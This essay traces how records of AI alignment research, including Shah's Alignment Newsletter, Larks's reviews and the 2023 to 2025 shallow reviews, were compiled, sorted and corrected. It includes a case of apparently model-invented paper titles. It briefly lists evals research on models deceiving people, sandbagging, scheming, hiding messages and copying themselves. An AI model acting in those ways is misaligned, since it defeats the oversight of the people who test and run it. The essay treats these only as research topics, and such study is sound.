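| Problems the agenda might help with | None | Added | Kept |
| Assumed difficulty of alignment | None | Added | Kept |
| Type of research | None | Added | Kept |
| Evidence used | Public documents and private correspondence | Public information | Public information |

The compilers had hoped to show funders how much money each agenda already had, but found this difficult. For large agendas they often wrote "N/A" and a guess such as "Millions?". Their figures for small agendas were more precise, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a group applying a theory of prediction from physics to neural networks. The 2024 edition is therefore a fairly good source on announced grants to small groups, but a poor one on the field's total spending. The compilers stopped collecting funding figures in 2025.

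#### Guesses about other people's work

The three new fields are the compilers' own judgements. For the first, they took a list of problems Dalrymple published in August 2023 and guessed which of them each agenda would affect if it succeeded. The compilers call the problems "orthodox", but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes them as noncanonical and specific to one view of the field. The page lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and only six under the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. These counts depend on a list that many of the researchers would not have chosen.

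The second field records how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to be useful, on a scale the compilers borrowed from Richard Ngo. At the easy end, a model's written reasoning is faithful and models are bad at deceiving people the first time they try. At the hard end, models seek power, hide messages in their output and interfere with their own training. "Pessimistic" means somewhere between the two. Ngo had called the easy end "average". The compilers called it "optimistic" in 2024, and in 2025 they used "optimistic" in their explanation of the method and "average" in the entries. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, has the target case "Average Case". This means the easy end of the scale, though a reader would naturally take it for the middle.

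The third field sorts research into engineering, studying behaviour, studying a model's internal workings, and mathematics or philosophy. The compilers added the last category themselves.

Alex Altair, who ran a small project on agent foundations, checked his entry in 2024 and asked for several corrections, which the compilers made. They had listed a problem that he did not think the project addressed, and had put the project at the hard end of the scale when he would have chosen the middle. He also gave them the project's new name, the name of a colleague they had left out, and a staff count of two. An entry that nobody from the agenda checked may contain just as many wrong guesses.

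#### Readers' corrections in 2024

Steven Byrnes had an entry in 2023 but not in 2024. Nanda's overview had also left out his research. Byrnes said the omission was fine and posted a link to his plans, and the compilers restored the entry. Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, under its full name and under its initials. Someone else proposed deleting a critique by Adam Gleave because it gave no reasons. The compilers kept the critique and put the objection in a footnote.

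One person had told the compilers not to publish the review, saying its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The compilers published it anyway, but warned readers that the list was "an exercise in quantity" and declined to comment on the quality of the work. If these reviews list 20 outputs for an agenda, that count doesn't indicate whether any of them worked.

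### How Arb Research made the 2025 edition

The third edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The previous edition came out at the end of December 2024, so the two overlap by about a month. Both include OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and RE-Bench, a test that compares AI systems with human experts at machine learning research. Anyone who adds up the outputs from the two editions will count such works twice.

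Arb Research began by collecting links by hand during the year. At about 300 links, with the number growing fast, the team decided to write software to help. The procedure then had roughly these steps:

1. Collect candidates. Besides the arXiv searches, the 120 or so selected researchers and the forum posts, the team used lists of links kept by four people, among them Zvi Mowshowitz. They also looked at conference and workshop pages and a year of Twitter.
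2. Extract the details of each work with a language model.
3. Have a language model discard links that look irrelevant and suggest an agenda for each of the rest.
4. Go through the remaining links by hand and reclassify them.
5. Divide about 70 agendas among the team and write the entries.
6. Ask ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, then ask 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

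The team gave the language models one simple task at a time and reported watching the results closely. They still found systematic omissions, so they went through the links again by hand. That pass could not recover links the model had already discarded, although the team had set the filter to discard cautiously. They also published their code and the 3,300 candidate links, so a historian can check whether a missing paper was never found or was found and rejected, which is impossible for Shah's newsletter or Larks's reviews. The team also asked a model to derive new categories from the papers, but the results were not very good.

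#### How many links

The review's introduction mentions 800 links, but its methods section gives about 700. The outputs under all the headings add up to about 825, so the figure of 800 probably counts some works more than once because they appear under several headings. The team also added many links by hand after the automatic collection, which could explain part of the difference. About 700 is the safer estimate of the number of separate works.

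The team attributed the increase from 300 links to 800 to a harder search and growth in the field, which they put at around 20% a year. If the number of links had grown at that rate, the 2025 edition would have had 360. About 440 of the 500 extra links would then have come from looking harder or listing more generously. The three totals are therefore almost useless as a measure of the field's growth.

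#### Two hours an entry

At two hours each, 70 entries take about 140 hours. That is about ten minutes for each of the 825 listings, even if the compilers spent no time on theories of change, staff numbers or critiques. They could not have read most of the papers, and they described skimming them and "staring at long lists".

Critiques were especially hard to find. The team looked for them through links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers, manual searches and Ahrefs, a tool that tracks links between websites. They thought technical critiques were somewhat rare and their own coverage was probably "severely lacking". They also left out most criticism of the social networks around the research. An agenda with no critique listed in 2025 may therefore have been criticized in places the team did not search.

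Expert reviewers may also have influenced which works appeared. The compilers thanked their helpers for suggesting literature as well as for comments, and researchers are likely to know their own papers best. Roland Pihlakas, one of those thanked, wrote or co-wrote three of the four outputs under mild optimisation, the attempt to build systems that settle for a good enough result. This may be only because few other people publish on the subject.

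Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition, which lists it as a funder of many agendas. The compilers disclosed the payment. They used both names in the entries, so a search for only one will miss some of the funder's grants.

### Agendas that had stopped or gone quiet

Leech's 2023 rule excluded anything that nobody had recently worked on. From 2024, the compilers carried old agendas forward and moved those that had dropped out of the main list to either the Graveyard or the list of agendas with no public output that year.

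| | No public output that year | Graveyard |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight; xAI's Tensor Programs | Future of Humanity Institute; MIRI's agent foundations work; the earlier OpenAI safety teams and many people who had left; Krueger's lab at Cambridge; ACS's work on interactions between language models |
| 2025 | Conjecture's Cognitive Software; Coordinal Research; Workshop Labs | Half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory; Science of Evals |

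Few of the other records list agendas that ended, and these lists are short enough to check. In 2025 the compilers asked people from most of the quiet or inactive agendas whether the review had missed anything. An agenda's presence on the 2025 lists is therefore much better evidence that it ended than its absence from Shah's newsletter.

The Graveyard, however, includes different kinds of ending. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed. Krueger's lab had moved, and the same edition lists it as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The compilers noted that some former MIRI researchers were still working on alignment elsewhere.

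The entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team caused an argument. The team had aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The compilers had described only the team's *name* as defunct. A commenter asked whether the team itself was gone too, since press reports described it as dissolved and its leaders had left. One of the compilers replied that another OpenAI group was continuing relevant work and that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda. The commenter agreed that the agenda was still active and dropped the objection.

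A year without public output did not mean that an idea had failed, either. The 2024 review listed no public output for Anthropic's work on overseeing a model's written reasoning. The 2025 review listed 17 outputs for chain of thought monitoring, a broader agenda with the same basic idea, and included Anthropic among its funders.

### The invented titles

The 2025 review's entry for AE Studio lists about 15 staff and three outputs. The company originally planned to use its consulting profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, and later moved towards technical alignment research. It looks for neglected ideas, preferably ones that make a system both safer and more capable.

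A commenter from the company reported three invented titles: *Learning Representations of Alignment*, *Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions* and *Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment*. The commenter thought that they combined themes from the company's real work, and that the mistake had gone unnoticed in review.

The critique with the placeholder link, *The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage*, does not seem to exist. This is a worse error than a wrong title on a correct link, because readers would think somebody had publicly attacked the company's approach. Apparently nobody clicked on the link before publication, since anyone who did would have noticed the problem.

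The compilers do not appear to have answered the comment, but they corrected the entry. By February 2026, the version on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's own website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, had the right titles and full lists of authors. The three works are about making a model represent itself and others in similar ways, regularities in how language models process text, and models that report having experiences. In the forum version, the compilers removed the false critique and left the field blank.

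Another reader asked how much AI had helped write the review. One of the compilers answered that they had written it entirely themselves and pointed to the description of how they had used language models. The answer is consistent with the AE Studio error if people wrote the text and a model supplied some of the details. But it does not explain how a fictional critique passed the close checking the team had described.

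The commenter did not know how many other sections had the same problem, but at least one had a related problem. In July 2026 the forum version still credited a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one section and to Said Boulite and colleagues under synthetic data. It also credited a paper on drawing out what a model knows without human labels to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in one place and to Haotian Jiang and colleagues under synthetic data. The synthetic data entry's own list of researchers includes Wichers and Wen but neither Boulite nor Jiang, so the credits to Boulite and Jiang are almost certainly wrong. The team used a language model to extract such details, which may have caused the errors.

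The largest sections contain smaller mistakes. The 57 outputs under red-teaming include two works that appear twice and a funder's list of research it would like to pay for. A related call for proposals appears among the capability evals.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the whole review, so the overall error rate is unknown. A historian using the 2025 edition should therefore open each link and take the title and authors from the work itself.

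### Mostly legible work

Arb Research tried to include early-stage research that outsiders would find hard to understand. The team admitted that they had generally failed and had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things somebody could already write a paper about.

The method makes this failure likely because a search of arXiv finds papers, and asking for an agenda's outputs favours people who publish often. Researchers who attack an existing model can publish several results in the time a theorist takes to define a question. Red-teaming has 57 outputs in 2025, while tiling agents, the study of how a system could modify itself without losing its goals, has four. The difference reflects how easily each kind of work produces papers at least as much as how much thought went into it.

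Looking for agendas adds to the problem because it excludes exploratory research. The compilers acknowledged in 2024 that this leaves out "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". A researcher with an idea but no name for it, no collaborators and no statement of aims has nothing for them to list.

The 2025 edition does contain some very speculative work, so the admission should not be taken too literally. One agenda, with seven outputs, is an attempt to describe an AI system's goals without assuming anything about its hardware or the kind of computation it runs. Blog posts helped here, because researchers could use them to publish half-formed ideas that no conference would have accepted. The most serious gap is ideas discussed only in private documents and conversations, which the compilers mostly left out.

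The 2023 edition has the least systematic method of the three, but it may be the best record of early-stage work. To include a project, Leech needed only to have heard of it. One full entry covers a two-person attempt to define disempowerment mathematically, which had $60,300 in funding and no known output. Another covers the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, which had published nothing that year. Under the later rules, the compilers would have listed both only by name at the bottom, without a summary or a theory of change.

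## Gaps, endings and later edits

Shah's last newsletter and Larks's decision to stop came less than six weeks apart, in July and August 2022. Each record had depended almost entirely on one person, and nobody continued either. The running records are therefore thinner for 2022 than for any other year since 2018, even though the field was growing quickly.

### How the Alignment Newsletter stopped

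The newsletter had been slowing down. Shah published 145 issues in the first three years, or about one every seven and a half days. The next 26 took more than nine months, or about one every eleven days. On the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, issue 171 is dated 23 January 2022 and issue 172 is dated 5 July.

In issue 172, Shah apologised for the gap and said he intended to start writing again, but could not commit to a weekly schedule. The issue contains only announcements and job advertisements, chosen because their deadlines had not yet passed, and no research summaries.

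Issue 173 followed about two weeks later. *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022), a blog post of 21 July that quotes the issue, gives the issue's date on LessWrong as 20 July. The issue ends with the usual invitation to send feedback and contains no farewell.

Shah does not seem to have announced the end later, either. LessWrong's *Alignment Newsletter* page lists nothing after issue 173 but still describes the newsletter as weekly. In May 2026, Shah's EA Forum profile still described writing the newsletter in the present tense. The break before issue 172 happened because Shah was busy and tired. That may also be why the newsletter ended, but Shah did not say so. A historian can date the last issue but not Shah's decision to stop.

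In 2019, CHAI announced that the newsletter now had set processes and standards, which might have allowed someone else to take over. By 2021, however, Shah was again writing most of it, mainly to explain his own views. Another editor could have kept the mailing list and spreadsheet going but could not have taken over explaining Shah's views.

### Why Larks stopped

On 30 August 2022, Larks posted a notice in case somebody else wanted to write the reviews. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy and by then had many conflicts of interest. Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

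The most detailed reason was that large funders had made small donors less important. The two that Larks named were Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to such causes. Larks thought a small donor could choose among three kinds of organisation:

- A large one that these funders support. Suppose it needs $1 million and a funder will pay whatever is missing. A donor who gives $1,000 merely saves the funder $1,000, so it hardly matters which such organisation the donor picks.
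- A large one that they have rejected. The donor is then quite likely to be wrong about it.
- A small one that they have not heard of. Larks probably could not help with these.

FTX went bankrupt that November, so part of this argument was out of date within three months.

Larks's reasons concerned donors and Larks's own circumstances, but readers also used the reviews as a record of the research. One reader didn't care where to donate, but relied on the reviews to catch up on missed papers and told beginners to read a dozen papers from each edition. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of Larks's notice suggested hiring a research assistant. Another thought the reviews could now do good by changing the large funders' minds. A third thought their total benefit might be higher than ever, because there was more activity and there were more decisions to make, but acknowledged that Larks's time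 had become more valuable too.

One reader had informally committed to taking over and asked when the next edition was due. Larks usually aimed for mid-December, in time for the American giving season. No successor seems to have appeared that December. Leech's review came out more than a year after the notice and indexed research agendas rather than comparing charities.

In a later discussion, Larks said the reviews had taken a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it had never been clear how many people they helped. They had received a lot of karma, but so had many posts that took far less effort. Some donors had told Larks that they benefited, sometimes years afterwards and generally without giving figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks learned of only long afterwards. Someone in the same discussion offered to pay for reports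 on 2022 and 2023. Another commenter guessed that most capable people would rather work for a large funder or do the research themselves than evaluate organisations.

### What covers 2022

Larks's last edition covers work up to 30 November 2021, and Leech's first review covers outputs from 2023, so neither covers the 13 months from December 2021 to December 2022. Shah's three issues from 2022 fill little of that gap. Issue 171 opens with debates from late 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers, and the other two contain almost no alignment research.

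A few other newsletters cover parts of the year. MIRI (2022) listed several pieces of alignment writing in its January newsletter, including two posts by Evan Hubinger and explanations of earlier research by people on a training programme he mentored. But much of what it listed involved MIRI's own staff and projects.

Dan Hendrycks, who had covered robustness for Shah, wrote the *ML Safety Newsletter*. According to *MLSN #4*, the newsletter was for empirical safety research and was meant to appeal to machine learning researchers in general. That issue covered work on how models can express uncertainty in ordinary language and on detecting inputs unlike the training data. The newsletter is a useful source for experimental papers that the forums overlooked, but a poor one for theory.

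Coverage improved in the second half of the year. In August, someone at Rethink Priorities started summarising the top posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong each week, and later used the summaries to write an overview of the main trends in AI safety discussions. The author warns that the overview leaves out good work published elsewhere and was written quickly, without the organisation's usual checks. The AI Alignment Forum's *Newsletters* page also links to four paper roundups by Quintin Pope, who had started them by October.

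Apart Research, a safety research group, started its weekly *ML Safety Updates* around September, at first as videos of four to six minutes. Esben Kran announced a written version in *Newsletter for Alignment Research*, which LessWrong's *Apart Research* page dates to 22 October. In that post, Apart pointed out that Shah had published only three issues that year, and promised to look beyond the usual safety channels and not to ignore an article because it had little karma.

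The first written issue has several paragraphs on Katja Grace's arguments against the standard case for AI risk, and summarises a reply by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein. Most other items get a sentence. The entry for one new agenda gives only its plan to study the theory of deep learning "using a pragmatic approach", and doesn't name its author. The updates are therefore better evidence of what people noticed in a given week than of what the research found.

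The worst gap is from February to June 2022, after issue 171 and before any of the weekly alternatives started. Larsen and Lifland's table shows who was working on what later that year, but not which papers came out during the gap. For theoretical work, a historian has to search the forums directly.

### A promise to announce the end

Apart foresaw that it might stop publishing its newsletter, and that by then the newsletter might have discouraged others from starting one. It promised that if it stopped, it would say so publicly and ask others to take over.

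The updates continued into 2023. ML & AI Safety Updates' *AI improving AI* (2023), from the first week of January, reported Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in interpretability. In April, Apart introduced a new design and a Spanish translation but paused its videos. Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28*, published later that spring, promised "another week of notes" and contained no indication that it would be the last.

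It does seem to have been the last. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter's *Apart Research* page listed the same text, then three years old, as the latest issue, although it described the newsletter as active and weekly. Apart does not seem to have made the promised announcement. Even a record with an organisation and several people behind it can stop without anyone announcing its end.

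### What is still running in late 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has kept its newsletters going longer. Hendrycks wrote *MLSN #4*, an issue of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, in the first person, but by *MLSN #7* CAIS was the named writer. In April 2023 CAIS launched a second publication, the *AI Safety Newsletter*, about events in AI safety generally. Issue 86 came out in November 2026, an average of about two issues a month. This newsletter is a good source on what happened and when, but it doesn't replace Shah's detailed summaries of papers.

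Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Apart had recommended in 2023 for general AI news, was also still writing in November 2026, and his posts included long accounts of new models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the newest of the agenda surveys, dates from July 2026 and has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

No 2026 shallow review seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. The 2024 edition came out at the end of December, so the 2026 edition is not yet late. The compilers had planned to discuss continuous updates once they had recovered from the 2025 edition, but there is no sign that such updates have begun. Arb Research's website for the review still has 2025 in its title. Until another edition appears, no yearly record covers alignment research published since the start of December 2025.

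The table shows which of the main records discussed so far cover each period. A listed record may be incomplete.

| Months | Yearly record | Shah's newsletter | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016–March 2018 | Larks | None | Future of Life Institute's map, January 2017 |
| April 2018–November 2021 | Larks | Weekly at first; every two weeks in summer 2019; slower from spring 2021 | Everitt and colleagues' review, May 2018 |
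| December 2021–January 2022 | None | Up to issue 171 | Nanda's overview; MIRI's newsletter |
| February–June 2022 | None | None | *ML Safety Newsletter* |
| July 2022 | None | Issues 172 and 173 | *ML Safety Newsletter* |
| August–December 2022 | None | None | *ML Safety Newsletter*; weekly forum summaries; Apart Research; Pope's roundups; Larsen and Lifland's table |
| 2023 | Leech's review, published before the end of the year | None | Apart Research until spring; CAIS's newsletters |
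| January–November 2024 | Shallow review, 2024 | None | *AI Safety Newsletter* |
| December 2024–November 2025 | Shallow review, 2025 | None | *AI Safety Newsletter*; first Singapore Consensus |
| December 2025–November 2026 | None yet | None | *AI Safety Newsletter*; AISafety.com's map, March; second Singapore Consensus, July |

### Changes after publication

Compilers can edit a post years after publishing it, and most of the compilers discussed here have corrected mistakes that readers pointed out. These corrections make the record more accurate but can remove evidence of what it originally contained. For example, one reader of the 2025 review did not understand an image, so a compiler added a caption and made the image stand out more. The reader's comment now refers to a problem that later readers cannot see. Comments can also preserve deleted text, such as the titles that a language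 model seems to have invented for AE Studio, so it is worth saving them with any copy of a review.

Copies of the same document can also describe its contents differently. The forum version of the 2025 review lists 34 "outputs" under capability evals, while the website version calls them 34 "papers". "Outputs" is more accurate, because some of them are not papers.

Apart's newsletter is hard to trace because its name kept changing. It was *ML Safety Updates* in October 2022, *ML & AI Safety Updates* in January 2023, *AI Safety Digest* in an April manuscript, and *Apart Newsletter* by number 27. Someone searching for only one of these names could easily conclude that the series stopped months before it did. Individual issues also have more than one title. The manuscript of *AI Safety Digest W14* has the same opening as an issue that Reletter lists as *Ethics or Reward?*, and number 28 went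 out as *Large language models might always be slightly misaligned*.

Apart also moved the newsletter to a different web address between October 2022 and April 2023, so links to the old address work only while Apart redirects them. Many links inside the issues could also break. The April manuscript uses shortened links for courses and jobs. If the shortening service closes, these will stop working, and most give little clue to where they led. Number 27 links to a Redwood Research tool through ngrok, a service that gives a program running on someone's own computer a public web address. The link fails when the program stops running. Links to arXiv papers are much more reliable, because each paper has a permanent number and readers can also search for its title.

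### Citing the version that readers saw

Issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter shows why it matters which copy a historian uses. The text accompanying the podcast, dated 21 July 2022, mistakenly has "overtrained" in its summary of the Chinchilla paper. The current copy on the Alignment Forum has "undertrained", with no note of a correction.

Shah most likely wrote "overtrained" by mistake and later corrected the forum post, while the podcast text stayed as it was. The blog post of 21 July can't confirm this because it quotes only the summary of Gopher. The forum copy may also have been right from the start, with the mistake only in the text sent to podcast listeners. An archived copy of the forum page from that week, or one of the original emails, would show which explanation is right.

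A citation should therefore identify the copy as well as the issue, such as "Rohin Shah, *Alignment Newsletter* #173, text published with the podcast, 21 July 2022." If the wording matters, a note can add that the current forum copy differs and give the date the historian read it. Saving the page in a public web archive also helps. The saved copy needs its own date because LessWrong's list gives only approximate ages, such as "3y" for the last two issues, which readers can't interpret without knowing when the copy was made.

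Wiki pages with a public history are easier to cite. The EA Forum numbers and dates each revision of its entry on the newsletter. The version of 17 April 2021, which survives in a copy of the *Alignment Newsletter* entry, describes Shah only as a researcher at DeepMind, so a reader might think that Shah founded the newsletter there. Version 1.13.0, from 22 May 2022, states that Shah was still a doctoral student when the newsletter began. That spring, an editor had changed the date of the entry's subscriber figure from March to May but still described the newsletter as weekly, although no issue had appeared for four months.

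## How the categories changed from one record to the next

No single record covers alignment research from 2018 to 2025, so anyone following a subject through those years has to use several. Because their compilers sorted the work differently, a subject can seem to appear, grow or vanish when only its heading has changed.

### The changing titles

Larks called the 2016 edition a review of "AI Risk" literature, the 2017 edition a review of "AI Safety" literature, and the editions from 2018 on reviews of "AI Alignment" literature. The series came to cover more organisations and more kinds of writing, although the titles suggest it became narrower. In the 2021 edition Larks used all three terms for much the same thing. The title has "AI Alignment", the opening sentence is about organisations working on AI safety, and a few lines later Larks describes the article as focusing on AI risk.

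The shallow reviews instead moved to a wider term. The first was the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, and the next two were reviews of "technical AI safety". The scope widened too, since Leech had agreed to include evals and other work that counts as safety but not as alignment.

In 2023 Leech complained that others had stretched the term "AI safety" for their own purposes, so people had already had to "half-abandon" it. Leech expected the same to happen to "alignment", since the word was confusing and brought in money and goodwill. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* cites Grietzer and Jha, who advised against using "alignment" because it had at least six meanings. Two of these are that an AI system solves problems as its user specifies and that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long run, and a system could easily do the first without the second.

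In 2021, Larks used "alignment" for the whole field, but by 2025 Arb Research treated value alignment as one of five kinds of safety work, alongside capability restraint, instruction-following, control and risk awareness.

### Matching the headings

The headings also had different purposes. Shah used them to divide an email into sections, while Larks gave each paper one as a search tag. Larks admitted to choosing the tags unscientifically and did not define them, so it is unclear how "NearTerm" differs from "ShortTerm". The headings in the shallow reviews form a hierarchy.

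The crosswalk matches headings that cover similar work. Shah did not use every newsletter heading in every issue.

| Subject | Shah's newsletter | Larks's tags, 2021 | Shallow review, 2023 | Shallow review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | No regular heading | None | Evals, under Understand existing models | Evals |
| What a network computes | Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability, under Understand existing models | White-box safety |
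| Learning goals from people | Learning human intent; reward learning theory | IRL; ValueLearning | Reward learning, under Control the thing | Assistance games and RL safety, under Black-box safety |
| Theory of agents | Agent foundations | AgentFoundations | Understanding agency, under Theory | Agent foundations, under Theory |
| Training models on their outputs | No single heading | None | Prosaic alignment, under Control the thing | Iterative alignment, under Black-box safety |
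| Using AI to supervise AI | Iterated amplification | Amplification | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Several agents together | Handling groups of agents | GameTheory | Understand cooperation, under Theory | Multi-agent first |
| Robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Goal robustness, under Control the thing | Goal robustness, under Black-box safety |
| Provably safe designs | Verification | None | Two plans under Theory | Safety by construction |
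| Company efforts | None | None | Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Labs |
| Policy and forecasting | AI strategy and policy; forecasting | Policy; Strategy; Scenarios; Forecasting | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Present-day problems | Near-term concerns | NearTerm; ShortTerm | None | None |
| General progress in AI | AI capabilities, later Other progress in AI | Capabilities | None | None |

Larks's other seven tags have no clear match: Community, Ethics, Fiction, Obstruction, Other, Overview and Translation.

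A reader of the policy row could easily mistake a compiler's decision for a change in the field. Policy research disappears from the crosswalk after 2021 because Leech excluded it, in a year that Leech called "the Year of Governance and Advocacy". Larks had discussed eight papers from GovAI, a research group on AI governance in Oxford, and tagged six Strategy or Policy. Only one of the eight, on how AI systems and people might learn to cooperate, would have an obvious place in the 2025 review.

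The structure of the shallow reviews also changed. The 2023 edition had five main branches. The compilers added one for safety by design in 2024, and the 2025 edition had eight. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the main division was now between black-box and white-box work instead of between control and understanding. Black-box researchers work mainly with what a model does, while white-box researchers look inside it. The new division is not strict. Steering is on the black-box side although it can involve changing a model's internal activity, and the compilers describe unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, as a mixture of the two.

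They also based the agendas less on "charisma" and more on the type of solution. In 2023 several entries named a person or organisation in the title, such as "Levoso Algorithm Interpretability" and "Redwood: control evaluations". By 2025 most names had moved from the titles into the text of the entries.

The changes in categories moved Michael Cohen's work between three headings. In 2021 Larks tagged Cohen's paper on cautious imitation as IRL. In 2023 and 2024, Cohen's name appears in the theory branch, under formal predictions of how powerful AI systems will behave. In 2025 it appears under RL safety, on the black-box side, with an output about pessimism as a way of making systems safe. Caution was already central to the 2021 paper, but someone following only the headings would think Cohen had changed fields twice.

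The next table gives the size of each main branch in 2025. A work that appears under several headings counts each time.

| Main branch, 2025 | Divisions with listed outputs | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | 4 companies | 54 |
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 |
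| Evals | 12 | 183 |

### Evals, from no tag to a main branch

Larks had no tag for evals in 2021, and three studies of this kind in the review had different tags. Larks tagged TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat misconceptions, as Other. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled actions in text-based games as ethical or unethical, partly to see how systems behaved in the games, and their paper was tagged ValueLearning. Finnveden's study of how GPT models' results on various tasks improve with scale was tagged Forecasting.

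In 2023, evals became a subcategory of work on understanding models. Leech estimated that 13 people were working on capability evals at ARC Evals, one of the main groups, and about 50 elsewhere. Leech wrote that evals meant to persuade governments to regulate were perhaps the most useful kind in the very short term but did not belong in a technical review.

In 2024 the compilers estimated that more than 100 people were working on evals, but described evals as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". Where other entries list the alignment problems that an agenda might help to solve, the evals entry has "none; a barometer for risk". A year later the compilers gave evals a main branch of their own, explaining that the section had become so massive. The change is therefore evidence of the amount of evals work, not of a higher opinion of it.

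Half of the branch's 183 listings in 2025 are in two of the 12 divisions that Arb Research used: red-teaming, with 57, and capability evals, with 34. Another 48 are about things a model might do without its developers' knowledge or against their wishes:

- deceiving people (13);
- recognising that it is in a test, or otherwise understanding its own situation (11);
- deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging (9);
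- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a long-term goal (7);
- hiding messages in its output (5);
- copying itself (3).

The remaining 44 are on autonomy, weapons of mass destruction, progress towards human-level AI, and miscellaneous properties.

The growth is real, since the compilers noticed it themselves and the staff estimates also rose, but its size is much harder to determine. Larks chose papers by organisation, so a missing tag for model testing does not mean that few people were doing it.

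### Interpretability, from one tag to 14 divisions

Shah had one heading for interpretability and Larks had one tag. The papers Larks tagged included two from CHAI on whether a trained neural network contains clusters of neurons with separate functions. The 2023 review has six entries under interpretability, and the 2025 review has 14 divisions.

Part of this increase came from moving in subjects that had been listed elsewhere. In 2023, lie detection tools were under "Control the thing", and studies of how a model's structure develops during training were next to interpretability, in a division about learning. Activation engineering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity to alter its output, had one entry under interpretability and another under control. By 2025 all three subjects had divisions in the white-box branch, which the compilers admitted "isn't very conceptually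 clean". A fairer count for 2023 would include the lie detection entry and the two on learning, for a total of nine instead of six.

Sparse coding is better evidence of growth within the subject. It had no entry of its own in 2023, when some early results appeared under the broader heading "ambitious interpretability". Estimated staff rose from 10–50 in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, which survives under other names

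In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a system infers what someone wants from what they do. Larks explained the idea behind one IRL paper with the example of a fence in the woods. An AI that finds the fence can reasonably infer that somebody wanted a fence, because fences do not appear by accident.

Reward learning was among the subjects Shah knew best in 2018, and Larks gave IRL its own tag in 2021, separate from ValueLearning. The 2023 entry on reward learning already sounds a little dated, because Leech wrote that people like those at CHAI were "still" looking at it. The heading became "Assistance games / reward learning" in 2024 and "Assistance games, assistive agents" in 2025. In an assistance game, an AI helps a person towards a goal that only the person knows. All three editions have practically the same theory of change, in which researchers find out what can go wrong when people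 are directly involved in training a model, then build tools that make it easier for the model to learn what those people want.

The entry lists five outputs in 2024 and five in 2025, but it looks smaller in the later edition because the rest of the review had grown so much.

Some work also moved between categories. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, is listed under assistance games and reward learning in the 2024 edition and under RL safety in the 2025 edition. The RL safety agenda has 11 outputs, and its description includes ways of inferring rewards with mathematical guarantees.

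Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a much larger descendant. AI companies train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which is also a way of learning what people want. Leech called this one of the "industrialised forms" of reward learning and put it under prosaic alignment, the largest entry in the 2023 review. The *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)* instead lists IRL and training on human feedback as examples of the same category. A historian who follows only the IRL tag to the assistance games entry will find a small academic subject and miss its widest application.

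### Agent foundations, from a third of the entries to an eighth

The newsletter had a heading for agent foundations, although Shah summarised little of the work. Larks's reviews had a tag for it, which Larks used broadly. One paper with this tag, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models an AI whose objective includes only some of the things people value. If the AI has to divide limited resources among five things but its objective includes only three, it sacrifices the other two. Someone compiling a survey in 2025 might well have put this paper under RL safety, which covers badly specified goals.

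The 2023 review has no agenda named "agent foundations", but the subject appears throughout its theory branch. That branch contains 18 of the 54 full entries, including eight under "Understanding agency". Leech described theory as finding what needs to be worked out and then working it out, and added, "This used to be all we could do." The 2024 edition omitted that remark and listed MIRI's agent foundations team in its Graveyard.

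In 2025 Agent foundations is the name of a single agenda with ten outputs. The whole theory branch has nine of the 74 divisions outside the Labs section, or about 12%, compared with 33% of the entries in 2023. This exaggerates the fall, because five of the 18 entries from 2023 were on subjects that no longer counted as theory or had dropped out of the main list:

- The two plans for provably safe AI belonged under Safety by construction.
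- The two entries on cooperation belonged under Multi-agent first.
- Conjecture's project had no public output.

Without these five, theory had 13 of 54 entries in 2023, or 24%. The remaining fall from 24% to 12% still does not measure people or effort. Many of the 2023 entries were for projects with one or two researchers, and a compiler who merges four of them into one entry lowers the count by three even if no one has left the field. The closure of MIRI's team is stronger evidence that work on theory declined, though some of its members continued elsewhere.

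### Two meanings of "control"

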